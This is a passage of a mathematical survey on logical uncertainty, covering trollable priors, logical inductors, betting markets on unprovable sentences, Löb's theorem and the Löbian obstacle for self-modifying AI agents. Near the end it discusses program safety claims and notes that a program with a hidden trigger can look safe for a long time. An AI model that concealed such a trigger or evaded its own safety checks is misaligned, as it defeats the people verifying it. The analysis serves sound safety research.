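| Goldbach false, digit even | 0.2 | 2/7 |
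| Goldbach false, digit odd | 0.2 | 2/7 |

The probability of Goldbach's conjecture drops from 0.6 to about 0.43 because of a digit unrelated to primes. Revealing the digit would return the probability to 0.6, but the announcer can move on to another theorem instead. Ten rounds of halving the odds bring the probability below 0.2%. To raise it, the announcer uses theorems of the form "if not x, then t", and twenty rounds of doubling the odds bring it above 99.9%. If PA settles the conjecture, the manipulation works until the proof or refutation arrives.

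Conditioning on provability does not prevent this. The announcer now targets the odds that PA does not refute x, provided these are not already 0 or infinite. The post's lemma for this case has an inequality pointing the wrong way, but the theorem survives with a more direct argument:

- Assume that PA does not refute x. Then it cannot prove both "if x, then t" and "if x, then not t". So if "PA proves that x implies t" had conditional probability above 1/2 for every theorem t, it would have less than 1/2 for every refutable t, and we would again have the impossible program.
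- Some theorem t therefore has conditional probability at most 1/2, and announcing "PA proves that x implies t" removes at least half of the cases in which PA does not refute x.
- If PA does refute x, it proves that x implies anything, so all of those cases remain.

The reasoner accepts that whatever PA refutes is false, so P(x) is at most the probability that PA does not refute x. Lowering that probability far enough therefore lowers P(x) too.

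*You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* shows that an announcer can be a threat even when its next move is easy to predict. Its argument concerns provability, but there is a shorter version for plain conditioning. Suppose the announcer goes through all the theorems t0, t1, t2, ... of PA in a fixed order and states "if x, then t0", "if x, then t1", and so on. The weight left on x after n + 1 announcements is P(x and t0 and ... and tn).

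Suppose this weight tended to some r > 0. Once it was below 1.1r, every further theorem would have probability above 0.9 given x and the theorems so far, and every refutable sentence would have probability below 0.1. A program could again separate theorems from refutable sentences, which is impossible. So the weight on x tends to 0 while "not x" loses no weight, and the probability of x tends to 0. This happens however well the reasoner can predict the list.

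Even without an adversary, a reasoner's own theorem prover might produce theorems in a misleading order. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* treats this as the main concern.

### Eisenstat's prior

In 2018 Sam Eisenstat found a computable prior that avoids the problem. Like Demski's prior, it draws random sentences from a distribution μ that gives every sentence positive probability, but it rejects a sentence only if it contradicts the earlier ones by propositional logic. A program can check this with truth tables. The new idea is to treat the random sequence as a model of the announcements. When the reasoner hears ψ as the n-th announcement, it conditions on "the n-th announcement is ψ", not just on ψ. Similarly, a contestant in the Monty Hall problem must consider how the host chose which door to open.

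The earlier proof relied on the fact that "not x" guarantees the truth of "if x, then t". It does not guarantee that "if x, then t" is the next announcement. Take a toy case in which the only other possible announcements are Goldbach's conjecture, "the digit is even" and their negations, all equally likely. Goldbach starts at 1/2. Ordinary conditioning on "if Goldbach, then even" lowers it to 1/3. Under Eisenstat's rule, the next informative announcement is equally likely to be

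- "Goldbach", which settles it as true
- "not Goldbach", which settles it as false
- "the digit is odd", which also makes it false
- "the digit is even", which leaves it at 1/2.

The new probability is 1/4 + 1/4 · 1/2 = 3/8.

More announcements of this kind can lower the probability of φ further, but only to a fixed limit. As long as φ is undecided, the next announcement is φ with probability at least μ(φ), and "not φ" with probability at least μ(not φ). The probability of φ therefore stays between μ(φ) and 1 − μ(not φ), whatever the announcer does. These bounds are weak for long sentences. Fewer than 100 sentences can have μ above 0.01, so the probability of nearly every sentence can still swing between 1% and 99% for a while.

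These swings die out. To see why, take a sentence φ that the announcements never decide.

1. Choose a finite set F of sentences that contains φ and has so much of the weight of μ that everything outside F together weighs less than 1% of μ(φ).
2. While φ is undecided, each draw is over 100 times as likely to be φ as to be something outside F. So with probability above 99%, draws from F settle φ before anything outside F comes up.
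3. There are only finitely many ways to assign "true" and "false" to the sentences in F. After some stage, the announcements have ruled out every assignment that they will ever rule out.
4. From then on, the process that settles φ is the same except for an error of about 1%. Since 1% was arbitrary, the probability of φ converges.

The assignments that survive step 3, and therefore the limit, depend only on which sentences the announcer eventually states, not on their order.

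If the announcer eventually states all the theorems of PA and nothing else, the limit is coherent over PA, and the probability of Con(PA) ends up strictly between 0 and 1. If the announcer states the theorems of PA plus "PA is inconsistent", the probability of Con(PA) goes to 0, although Con(PA) is true. An announcer who stated every truth of arithmetic would bring every probability to the right value, but no program can do this.

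Even with a truthful source, the probability of an undecided sentence is odd. The prior gives probability 1 to every sentence being settled eventually, so the probability of Con(PA) is the probability that the source will eventually announce Con(PA) rather than its negation. A source that announces only theorems of PA will never announce either one.

### Why the prior learns so little

*Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020) calls Eisenstat's prior "dumb". The prior has no hypotheses about hidden regularities and assumes only that any law will eventually be announced. Suppose a program returns an error on one input in ten, with no other pattern. A million announced results barely change the prior's probability of an error on the next input. A logical inductor would learn the one-in-ten frequency, by the same theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues that covers the digits of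 π. Eisenstat's prior also has no counterpart to provability induction.

Adding the modified prior's infinite lists would destroy computability. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* (2018) explains that nobody can know in advance how long to wait for a listing program to state φ, if it ever will. The post proposes sampling programs that accept or reject sequences of sentences within a time limit, so that a reasoner could learn which constraints the announcements obey. But its author soon found that some useful constraints can end up rejecting both φ and "not φ". The procedure then drops them, so the prior becomes nearly certain that they will fail one day.

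*Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* sketches a general obstacle. Suppose that a reasoner

- gives positive probability to every list of announcements that a program can produce
- is certain that whatever the announcer states is true
- never gives φ and "not φ" probabilities that add up to more than 1.

One possible list consists of all the theorems of PA. If the announcer follows it, rival forecasts fail one by one, and eventually the reasoner is 90% sure that the announcer will follow it forever. Every theorem of PA then has probability at least 90%, and every refutable sentence at most 10%. A program that computed these probabilities could separate theorems from refutable sentences, which no program can do, so the reasoner is not computable.

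Eisenstat's prior avoids this problem because it gives each particular infinite list probability 0. Logical inductors also avoid it, because they do not learn by conditioning a single consistent prior. A trader can specialise in one kind of sentence and profit from patterns there without forecasting everything the deductive process will ever prove.

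## 2024: Bets on sentences that no proof may settle

A trader who buys Con(PA) from a logical inductor over PA never collects $1, because no theorem of PA settles the bet. *Payment Channels with Proofs* (2025) describes cryptocurrency bets on whether someone will have a proof of a sentence by a deadline. If Alice stakes 50 coins that Bob will have no proof, and Bob stakes 10 coins that he will, the implied probability that he will have one is 10/60, or about 17%. If only proofs from PA count, Con(PA) and its negation should both end up priced near 0.

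Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, propose a market that pays out on whether a sentence is true without waiting for a proof. Two traders who disagree about a sentence play a game in which they name particular numbers until a program can check the statement that remains.

### Two objections to logical induction

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh object that logical induction ignores what quantifiers mean, so it does not capture how φ(n) relates to "there is an n with φ(n)". The plausible worlds can violate this relation at first, but the deductive process eventually lists every theorem such as "if φ(7), then there is an n with φ(n)". In the limit, therefore, "there is an n with φ(n)" is at least as probable as each of its cases.

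A similar result holds before the limit. Suppose a program can quickly write down the sentences φ(1), φ(2), φ(3), and so on. By Theorem 4.5.4 of Garrabrant and colleagues, on day n the price of "there is a k with φ(k)" is at least the price of φ(n), up to an error that tends to 0 as n grows. This holds even if the inductor can't yet settle either sentence.

Logical induction lacks a link in the other direction, since its limiting prices violate the Gaifman condition. But Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh concede that the limiting prices in their own market would also violate it.

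Their second objection is that logical induction takes a formal theory as given and gives no reason to believe it. They would like the explanation to be that good theories make a lot of money on the market.

The best reply is that a logical inductor need not start from PA. Garrabrant and colleagues allow the deductive process to be any computable sequence of sentences, such as the results of particular computations. An inductor that sees only such results gives positive weight to every theory that is consistent with them and whose axioms a program can list. A theory that predicts a wrong result loses its weight. Conditioning on PA then produces an inductor over PA, so PA can be one hypothesis among many.

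This reply works only up to a point, because a false theory can predict the result of every finite computation correctly. One example is PA plus "PA is inconsistent", which proves the same facts about particular numbers as PA does. A trader who bets according to this theory can lose money only if the market settles bets on the quantified sentences themselves.

### Why daily payments fail

Bets on the simplest quantified sentences are easy to set up. A bet on a Σ1 sentence such as "this program halts" can pay $1 if the program halts. A bet on a Π1 sentence can pay $1 immediately, and the holder returns the money if a counterexample turns up.

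We could try to extend this to Σ2 sentences of the form "there is an x such that for all y, R(x,y)". On day t, the market takes back any payment from the previous day, then pays $1 if some x ≤ t satisfies R(x,y) for all y ≤ t.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give a counterexample, the sentence "some x is at least as large as every y". It is false, because x + 1 is always larger than x. But on day t the number x = t is at least as large as every y up to t, so the holder of this false sentence has $1 every day.

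A cleverer payment rule would not help. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's Lemma 1.2 states that no program can assign daily values to all Σ4 sentences, or to all Π4 sentences, so that each sentence's values tend to 1 if it is true and to 0 if it is false. Σ4 and Π4 sentences have four alternating quantifiers. "The value tends to 1" means that for every margin there is a day such that on all later days the value is within that margin of 1. This statement has only three alternating quantifiers and is Π3, so if such a program existed, every Σ4 sentence would be equivalent to a Π3 sentence, which is impossible. The lemma also rules out scoring rules whose payments to a forecaster who gave probability p tend to log p if the sentence is true and to log(1 − p) if it is false.

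The lemma is correct, but daily payments fail sooner than it suggests: they work for Σ1 and Π1 sentences and fail at the next level. Rounding the daily values to 0 or 1 would give computable guesses that converge to the truth, and by the limit lemma no program can produce such guesses for all Π2 sentences.

### The verification–falsification game

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh adapt a game from the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka. In the game, a Verifier tries to make a sentence come out true, and a Falsifier tries to make it come out false.

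1. If the sentence starts with "there is an n", the Verifier names a finite set of numbers. The sentence becomes the claim that at least one of them works.
2. If the sentence starts with "for all n", the Falsifier names a finite set of numbers. The sentence becomes the claim that all of them work.
3. The players continue until a program can check the remaining claim. The Verifier wins $1 if it is true, and the Falsifier wins $1 if it is false.

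In Hintikka's version, players name single numbers. Naming a set instead is useful to a player who has narrowed a question down to a few cases. A classic example from outside arithmetic is the proof that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. If √2^√2 is rational, it is such a power. If it is irrational, raising it to the power √2 gives 2, which is rational. A player who knows this proof can name both candidates without knowing which one works.

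To turn the game into a bet, a buyer and a seller put up $1 between them. At a price of 70 cents, the buyer pays 70 cents and plays the Verifier, and the seller pays 30 cents and plays the Falsifier. A share of a "there is" sentence is an option, because its holder can exchange it for a claim about any finite set of cases. The holder of a "for all" share must accept whichever cases the opponent names.

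Con(PA) is a Π1 sentence, so to bet against it, the seller has to name some numbers, say 2430 and 10^50. A program checks whether either number codes a PA-proof of 0 = 1. Neither does, so the buyer collects $1. The buyer wins whatever numbers the seller names, and nobody needs to prove Con(PA). A trader who believes that PA is inconsistent will keep selling and keep losing money, even though no computation could refute this false theory.

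Goodstein's theorem is a Π2 sentence. To bet against it, the seller has to name a starting number, say 3. The buyer computes the Goodstein sequence 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0 and names step 5, where it reaches 0. The buyer can answer any other starting number the same way. This strategy is a short program, even though PA does not prove the theorem.

The game also gives the right result for the sentence "some x is at least as large as every y". The buyer has to name x first, say 1,000, and the seller answers with y = 1,001. Daily payments failed because they let x grow along with y.

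### What the theorems establish about prices

The traders in this market are polynomial-time programs, and each can spend only its own money. A trader decides how many shares of each sentence to buy at each price and which numbers to name. It can pass for a day if it is still computing its move. The market price of φ is the p at which demand for φ at price p equals demand for "not φ" at price 1 − p. Demand for a sentence depends only on its own price and never rises as that price rises, so a simple search finds p. Logical induction needs a fixed-point argument to find prices because its traders can respond to all the prices at once.

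Taken together, the traders always hold equal numbers of shares of φ and of "not φ", so they win exactly as many games as they lose. It follows that no trader can gain unlimited cash while risking only a limited amount. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh derive three results from this:

- The price of every sentence converges (Theorem 3.2).
- If some program playing the Verifier beats every computable opponent, the price tends to 1 (Theorem 3.4).
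- If some program playing the Falsifier beats every computable opponent, the price tends to 0 (Corollary 3.5).

The argument for Theorem 3.4 is that if the price were below 1 − ε on infinitely many days, a trader could buy on those days, play the winning program, collect $1 each time and profit without limit.

But Theorem 3.4 and its corollary cannot both hold as stated. Every true Π2 sentence has a winning program, which searches for a matching n whenever the opponent names an m. The search always ends because the sentence is true. Every true Σ2 sentence also has a winning program, which has the right number built in. If both results held, the prices would therefore converge to the truth about every Π2 sentence. But the definition of the market requires a program to compute the prices, and by the limit lemma no program can compute prices that converge in this way.

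The gap appears to be in the step where the trader collects $1, because the opponent can pass forever. Suppose Con(PA) costs 70 cents and a trader with $7 buys ten shares. The sellers have already paid their 30 cents a share, so they lose nothing by never naming a number. The trader has no cash left, no game ever finishes, and the price can stay at 70 cents.

A deadline for each move would close this loophole. Bets on Con(PA) would then pay out, and the price of Con(PA) would tend to 1. If a Π1 sentence is false, some trader has a counterexample built in, so the sentence's price would tend to 0. With deadlines, market prices could therefore converge to the truth value of every Π1 and Σ1 sentence.

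With deadlines, the buyer of a true Π2 sentence can lose. For example, the buyer of Goodstein's theorem can lose if the seller names a starting number whose sequence doesn't end before the deadline, and the sequence starting from 4 takes more than 10^100,000,000 steps. As long as a program runs the market, no choice of deadlines can make Theorem 3.4 hold for all Π2 sentences.

No computable market can combine this success on Π1 sentences with coherence over PA in the limit, so this market would have to give up the coherence that logical induction keeps.

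The theorems also describe prices only in the limit. The informal version of the paper, *betting on what is un-falsifiable and un-verifiable*, acknowledges that there is no result about prices before the limit, such as a price of 0.1 for a claim about a distant digit of π. Logical inductors do have such a guarantee.

The cost of computing moves is also a practical problem. If only one side needs a long search, the price partly reflects the cost of that search. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest selling playing strategies in a separate market, so that the strategies' cost could be added back to the estimated probability.

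### A true sentence with no winning program

Suppose now that opponents always reply, with no time limit. Some true sentences still have no winning program. Let H be this Π3 sentence:

H is the sentence "for every program e there is a number n such that for all m, if e halts at step m, then m ≤ n."

H is true, and PA proves it. If e halts, we can take n to be the step at which it halts. If e never halts, any n works.

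A program that always won as the Verifier would have to answer each e with a finite set of numbers, at least one of which works. Let N be the largest number in the set. Then e either halts by step N or never halts, so we could find out which by running e for N steps. This would solve the halting problem, so no such program exists. For a similar game, *Classical realizability and arithmetical formulæ* (2014) proves that a winning strategy exists exactly when the sentence is true. For H, however, no program can follow such a strategy.

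No program always wins as the Falsifier either. Its first move is always the same list of programs, and some Verifier has the right halting steps for that list built in. The theorems do not determine the price of H. If the sellers are good at naming programs that run for longer than the buyers expect, the buyers lose and the price of H stays low, even though H is true.

| Sentence | Does PA prove it? | Limiting price in a logical inductor over PA | Does a program always win for the buyer? |
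|---|---|---|---|
| Con(PA) | No | Strictly between 0 and 1 | Yes |
| Goodstein's theorem | No | Strictly between 0 and 1 | Yes |
| H | Yes | 1 | No |

*Betting on what is un-falsifiable and un-verifiable* raises the possibility that the price of such a sentence depends on the order in which traders enter the market. It also suggests that a sentence's probability should lie between two bounds. The lower bound is what the best Verifier program can guarantee against every opponent, and the upper bound is what the best Falsifier program has to concede. For H the bounds are 0 and 1, which allow any probability.

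The same difficulty affects one of the applications Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest, which is betting on long-run statistical results, such as the frequency that a series of experiments approaches. Statements about such results are also Π3. To win, a buyer must be able to compute how many experiments bring the frequency within any given margin of its limit, not just know that it converges.

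### The connection with constructive mathematics

In constructive mathematics, a proof of "there is an n with φ(n)" must give a way to find such an n, and a proof of "A or B" must prove one of the two. In the lecture slides *A Semantics of Evidence for Classical Arithmetic*, Coquand (2009) describes a constructive proof as a winning strategy in a game like this one. The proof of H above is not constructive, because it uses the fact that e either halts or never halts but does not determine which.

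Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call a sentence constructively true if some program always wins for the Verifier. Informally, a sentence's price is the probability that traders will construct an x that holds up against every y that traders will construct. If a suitable x is hard to find, that lowers the price.

This notion of truth differs from provability in any theory. Boyer and Sandu (2012), in *Between proof and truth*, show that a proof in PA does not always yield a winning program, as with H. They also show that no sound proof system, constructive or otherwise, captures all the sentences that have one. These sentences include every true Π1 sentence, and no program can list all of those without also listing false ones.

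H would have a winning program under Coquand's rule, which lets the Verifier change her answer after seeing the opponent's reply. In the game for H, she first names n = 0. If the opponent finds a step m at which e halts, she changes her answer to m, and the opponent has no further reply. *Learning, Realizability and Games in Classical Arithmetic* (2010) describes the same kind of strategy for a basic case of the law of excluded middle. The player starts with no knowledge, learns a fact from each lost game, and goes back to try again.

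With moves of this kind, Boyer and Sandu find a connection between proofs and winning programs. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest using this connection to measure a theory's strength as the most money a trader could earn by following only the theory when trading and playing. This would make precise their idea that good theories make money.

It is hard to decide when to pay out a bet. After the Verifier names 0, the opponent may take arbitrarily long to find m, so any payment might have to be reversed. *betting on what is un-falsifiable and un-verifiable* first considers repeated games in which a share can be worth $1, then $0, then $1 again, and notes that the market then cannot determine how much money a trader really has. It avoids this problem by letting each player choose only once. This restriction is also why no program can always win with H.

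## From 2013 to now: What a reasoner can believe about its own soundness and behaviour

PA cannot prove its own consistency, and an AI system that reasons about its own code has similar difficulty with many sentences about itself, such as "everything I prove is true" or "I will never delete a user's files". If the system acts only on what it can prove, Löb's theorem limits how far it can trust itself. The limits are looser for a system that acts on probabilities, and they depend on whether a claim covers an unlimited future or only a finite run.

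### Löb's theorem

Let □φ stand for the sentence "PA proves φ". Anyone who trusts PA accepts □φ → φ ("if PA proves φ, then φ") for every sentence φ. In 1955 Martin Löb showed that PA proves this implication only when it also proves φ itself.

**Theorem.** If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

*Proof.* We need three facts about PA:

- If PA proves φ, it also proves □φ, because □φ is then a true Σ1 sentence.
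- PA proves that □(φ → ψ) and □φ together imply □ψ, because joining the two proofs and adding one step gives a proof of ψ.
- PA proves □φ → □□φ, because it can formalise the argument for the first fact.

Suppose PA proves □φ → φ. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence ψ that PA proves equivalent to □ψ → φ.

1. PA proves ψ → (□ψ → φ), so by the first two facts it also proves □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ).
2. PA proves □ψ → □□ψ by the third fact. Together with step 1, this gives □ψ → □φ.
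3. Since PA proves □φ → φ, it now proves □ψ → φ.
4. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ. So PA proves ψ, and therefore also □ψ.
5. From □ψ and step 3, PA proves φ. ∎

If φ is 0 = 1, the implication □φ → φ amounts to Con(PA). Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is therefore a special case of Löb's theorem, as Levine points out in *Math for AI Safety* (2026). The proof also works for any stronger theory with recognisable axioms.

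### The Löbian obstacle

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve others in turn. Löb's theorem is an obstacle to the simplest version.

Suppose an agent takes an action b only if a theory T proves Good(b), the sentence "b is safe". The agent is considering building a successor that follows the same rule with the same theory but finds proofs much faster. It cannot foresee what the successor will do, but it knows that the successor will do b only if T proves Good(b). To conclude that the successor's actions will be safe, the agent needs the implication "if T proves Good(b), then Good(b)" for every b the successor might choose. By Löb's theorem, T proves this implication only for actions that T already proves safe. If T proved it for every action, T would prove that every action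 is safe, including the harmful ones.

So the agent cannot approve the successor just on the grounds that T's proofs are trustworthy. It could have other grounds for approval, such as the successor controlling nothing dangerous. It could also check each proof as the successor produces it, but this gives up much of the benefit of a faster successor.

The difficulty arises even when the successor is identical to the original. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that a machine about to rewrite its code cannot even affirm that its present reasoning is sound. It suggests using the second agent as a theorem-proving assistant that can think but not act. The first agent then has to judge only particular conclusions, rather than accept in advance everything the assistant might conclude. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting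 which parts of its code it may rewrite.

Using a weaker theory for the successor also works, but only for a while. ZFC proves that every theorem of PA is true, so an agent that uses ZFC can approve a successor that uses PA. That successor then has to choose a still weaker theory for its own successor. An agent would normally want a successor that can prove more than the agent itself can.

### Proofs about one's own choices

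Löb's theorem can also help agents. Levine describes FairBot, a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. FairBot reads its opponent's source code and cooperates if and only if PA proves that the opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other. To see why, let φ be "both cooperate". If PA proves φ, both programs find a proof and cooperate, so φ is true. PA can verify this reasoning, so it proves □φ → φ, and by Löb's theorem it proves φ.

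The same reasoning can lead an agent to a bad choice. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", where x is greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

Let φ be "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". If PA proves φ and the agent's proof search is long enough, the agent takes the $5. Then φ is true, because the agent gets $5 and the claim about the $10 is vacuously true when the agent doesn't take it. So PA proves □φ → φ, and by Löb's theorem it proves φ. The agent therefore takes the $5.

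PA proves nothing false here, since φ is true of an agent that takes the $5. The agent's mistake is treating φ as information about what would happen if it took the $10. Probabilities alone don't solve this problem. If the agent is certain it will not take the $10, the probability of any outcome given that it takes the $10 is 0/0, which is undefined.

### Trust with a deadline

Löb's theorem applies to proofs of any length. If we limit the length, then for any particular φ and k, PA proves "if φ has a PA-proof of at most k symbols, then φ". If such a proof exists, PA proves φ. If none exists, PA proves this by a finite check. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) notes that ZFC similarly proves the consistency of any finite set of its own axioms.

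This is little help to an agent that acts only on proofs, because checking every possible proof of at most k symbols could take as long as the successor's own search. Logical inductors can avoid the search. Suppose a program quickly lists sentences φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, ..., and let f be any computable function. Each sentence "if φ_n has a PA-proof of at most f(n) symbols, then φ_n" is a theorem of PA and is quick to write. By provability induction, the price of the nth such sentence on day n tends to 1 as n grows.

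An inductor over PA can even learn to trust proofs from stronger theories in this way. Suppose ZFC is consistent and each φ_n is a claim that a finite computation can check. ZFC cannot prove a false φ_n, because it would also prove the negation by carrying out the computation. So each sentence "if φ_n has a ZFC-proof of at most f(n) symbols, then φ_n" is a theorem of PA, and the probability the inductor assigns it on day n tends to 1.

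### Self-trust in logical inductors

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that logical inductors learn to trust their own later prices (Theorem 4.12.4). Let f(n) be a later day that a program can work out quickly enough, p_n a probability that can depend on prices so far, and E_n(X) the inductor's expected value of X on day n. Then

E_n(1(φ_n) · I_n) ≳ p_n · E_n(I_n).

Here 1(φ_n) is 1 if φ_n is true and 0 if it is false. I_n indicates whether the price of φ_n on day f(n) will be above p_n. It is 0 for prices up to p_n, rises steadily to 1 over a short interval above p_n, and stays at 1 for higher prices. The sign ≳ means that any shortfall on the left tends to 0 as n grows.

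If we divide both sides by E_n(I_n), the inequality roughly means that today's probability of φ_n, given that its later price will be above p_n, is at least about p_n. For example, suppose a sentence costs 20 cents now. If we assume that it will later cost more than 95 cents, its price today should be at least about 95 cents under that assumption.

A trader could exploit an inductor that kept violating this inequality. On day n, the trader buys a bet that pays 1(φ_n) · I_n and sells p_n bets that each pay I_n. Because the inequality is violated, the trader has some cash left over. On day f(n), it sells I_n shares of φ_n, but only if they cost more than p_n each. The bet it bought covers what it owes on those shares, and the money from selling the shares covers what it owes on the bets it sold, so it keeps the cash left over from day n.

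I_n has to rise gradually because of liar sentences. Let φ_n be equivalent to "the price of φ_n on day f(n) is below 50 cents". If the price is at least 50 cents, φ_n is false. With a sharp cut-off, the theorem would wrongly require the inductor to give φ_n a probability of at least about 1/2 in that case. The gradual version gives little weight to prices barely above 50 cents, where the price of this sentence tends to be.

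This self-trust doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because it is approximate and concerns prices on particular days, which PA can compute. But it doesn't establish how soon the errors become small, and it covers only the inductor's own later prices, not those of a successor with a different design. Those later prices can also be wrong. If the price of Con(PA) is going to settle at 0.7, the inductor can predict this accurately, but the price will still be 0.3 too low.

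Others have looked for forms of self-trust that don't depend on proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. They sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility preserve their own properties over time. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers an estimator that revises its estimates in response to arguments that fall short of proof. If the estimator trusted itself, it would change its estimate of φ when given an argument that a good argument for φ exists, even without seeing the good argument itself. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to forbid this, but testing it properly would require a much clearer idea of how such an estimator works.

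### Trust in the limit

The self-trust theorem covers any day that a program can compute, but not the limit of the prices, which no program can compute. Garrabrant (2016), in *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, asks whether some logical inductor over PA meets two further conditions for every sentence φ:

- PA proves that the limiting price P∞(φ) exists and lies between 0 and 1
- the difference between E_n(P∞(φ)) and P_n(φ) tends to 0, where P_n(φ) is the price on day n.

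*Logical Inductors that trust their limits* also gives an example that meets the first condition but not the second. The example is the usual inductor with an added rule that sets all prices to 0 forever if the deductive process ever turns out to be inconsistent. PA is consistent, so the rule never applies and the prices are unchanged. But the rule lets PA prove that the limits exist, because the usual proof covers the case where PA is consistent, and the limits are all 0 if it is not.

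Now let φ be a tautology, such as "0 = 0 or not 0 = 0". The price of φ tends to 1. But PA proves that the limiting price of φ is 1 if PA is consistent and 0 if PA is inconsistent, so the inductor's expectation of that limiting price tends to the inductor's probability for Con(PA). If that probability is 0.7, the inductor is almost certain of φ but its expected value for the limiting price of φ is about 0.7.

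The missing 0.3 comes from nonstandard models in which the deductive process reaches a contradiction on a nonstandard day. The problem disappears when the price is taken at a fixed deadline, day f(n) for any computable function f. PA can compute the tautology's price on that day, so the expected price tends to 1.

A commenter on the post proposed a different rule. If the deductive process ever turned out to be inconsistent, it would go back to its last consistent stage and keep adding sentences that don't contradict what it already has. PA then proves that the process is consistent whether or not PA itself is consistent, which fixes the example. But the commenter later marked a key step of the general proof as false. The step assumes that, for all but finitely many n, PA proves the sentence "the price on day n is within ε of its limit". PA proves that the price eventually stays that close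 to its limit, but this doesn't imply that it can prove the sentence for any particular n.

The same commenter argued that learning Con(PA) should not, on average, change an inductor's expected price for φ on day f(n). This is plausible because the price of Con(PA) converges. If high prices on day f(n) were noticeably more likely given Con(PA), observing them would have to keep moving the price of Con(PA), and a trader could profit from the difference. So the consistency of PA affects an inductor's beliefs about its limiting prices, but eventually not its beliefs about its prices on any computable date.

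Nobody seems to have answered Garrabrant's question yet.

### What a program will never do, and what it will always do

Many safety claims about a program are sentences of arithmetic once we fix the program's code and the inputs it can receive. "It never deletes a file" is a Π1 sentence, because a computer can check each step of each possible run. "It eventually answers every query" is a Π2 sentence, because it means that for every query there is a step at which the answer appears.

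| Claim | Form | If the claim is true | If the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program never does X | Π1 | PA may be unable to prove it; if so, the limiting price is strictly between 0 and 1 | PA refutes it, and its price tends to 0 |
| The program eventually answers every query | Π2 | PA may be unable to prove it; if so, the limiting price is strictly between 0 and 1 | PA may be unable to refute it; if so, the limiting price is also strictly between 0 and 1 |
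| The program does not do X in the first k steps | Checkable | PA proves it, and its price tends to 1 | PA refutes it, and its price tends to 0 |

(The prices are those of a logical inductor over PA.)

We can turn any Π1 sentence into a safety claim by writing a program that searches for a counterexample to the sentence and does X only if it finds one. So the theorem about true Π1 sentences applies to safety claims. If computable guesses converge to a coherent distribution, then for some program that never does X, the limiting probability that it never does X is below 1%.

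The "true until refuted" method avoids this, but it would be useless as a safety check because it approves every unsafe program until the harm happens. For claims like "the program eventually answers every query", no computable method of guessing converges to the right answer for every program.

These are worst cases, and a program's designers can often choose a structure that makes its safety easy to prove. They can also make a claim simpler by adding a deadline. "It answers every query of n symbols within 2^n steps" is a Π1 sentence, so a single late answer refutes it. If we also limit the length of the queries, the claim becomes finite, and PA either proves or refutes it.

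A user who will run a program for at most 10^20 steps needs only a claim about those steps. That claim has the same truth value in nonstandard models as in the standard one, so the only uncertainty left is about the result of a long computation.

If a program never shows some behaviour, a logical inductor eventually learns not to expect that behaviour by any computable deadline. But the guarantee doesn't limit how long this learning takes, so we can't use it to decide whether to trust the inductor's probability that the behaviour will occur in the next 10^20 steps. A program with a hidden trigger at step 10^15 may look just like a safe one for a long time.

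### Logics that leave out introspection

Philosophers and computer scientists often model knowledge and belief with logics that resemble the logic of provability. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, points out that several standard ones meet the conditions for Löb's theorem if they allow self-referential sentences:

- the agent knows every theorem of the logic
- the agent knows whatever follows from what it knows
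- if the agent knows φ, it knows that it knows φ (positive introspection).

These correspond to the three facts in the proof of Löb's theorem. The usual logics of knowledge also assume that whatever the agent knows is true. Löb's theorem then implies that the agent knows everything, including contradictions. Standard logics of belief have a similar problem when they require that the agent never believe a contradiction.

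Ahrenbach's solution is to give up positive introspection. In one proposed logic, an agent may believe φ only if it doesn't believe that it fails to know φ. In a weaker version, it may believe φ only if it doesn't know that it fails to know φ. Ahrenbach shows that positive introspection does not follow in these logics, so the usual proof of Löb's theorem fails.

But this isn't enough to keep them consistent once self-referential sentences are allowed. Let λ be a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not know λ". If the agent knew λ, then λ would be true, so the agent would not know it. This proves that the agent does not know λ, which is what λ states, so λ is a theorem. The agent knows every theorem, so it knows λ, which is a contradiction. The argument assumes only that whatever the agent knows is true and that the agent knows every theorem, and both proposed logics keep these assumptions.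 The problem doesn't arise in Ahrenbach's models because they contain no sentence like λ.

A theory of belief is easier to keep consistent, because beliefs can be false. The system RKf of Cieśliński and colleagues, which also lacks positive introspection, is a consistent example. If we count a sentence as believed when RKf gives it probability 1, the agent believes every theorem and whatever follows from its beliefs, and it never believes a contradiction.

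None of these logics fits a reasoner with limited time, because such a reasoner does not know every theorem. A reasoner that believes a sentence when its probability is above 99% also violates the rule that it must believe the consequences of its beliefs. It can give each of two sentences a probability of 99.5% and their conjunction only 99%, so it believes both sentences but not the conjunction. Löb's proof needs that rule, so it does not apply to belief in this sense.

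### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all three of these properties:

- it is accurate, meaning that it never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know"
- people trust it, meaning that they assume it is accurate
- it has human-level reasoning, meaning that it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

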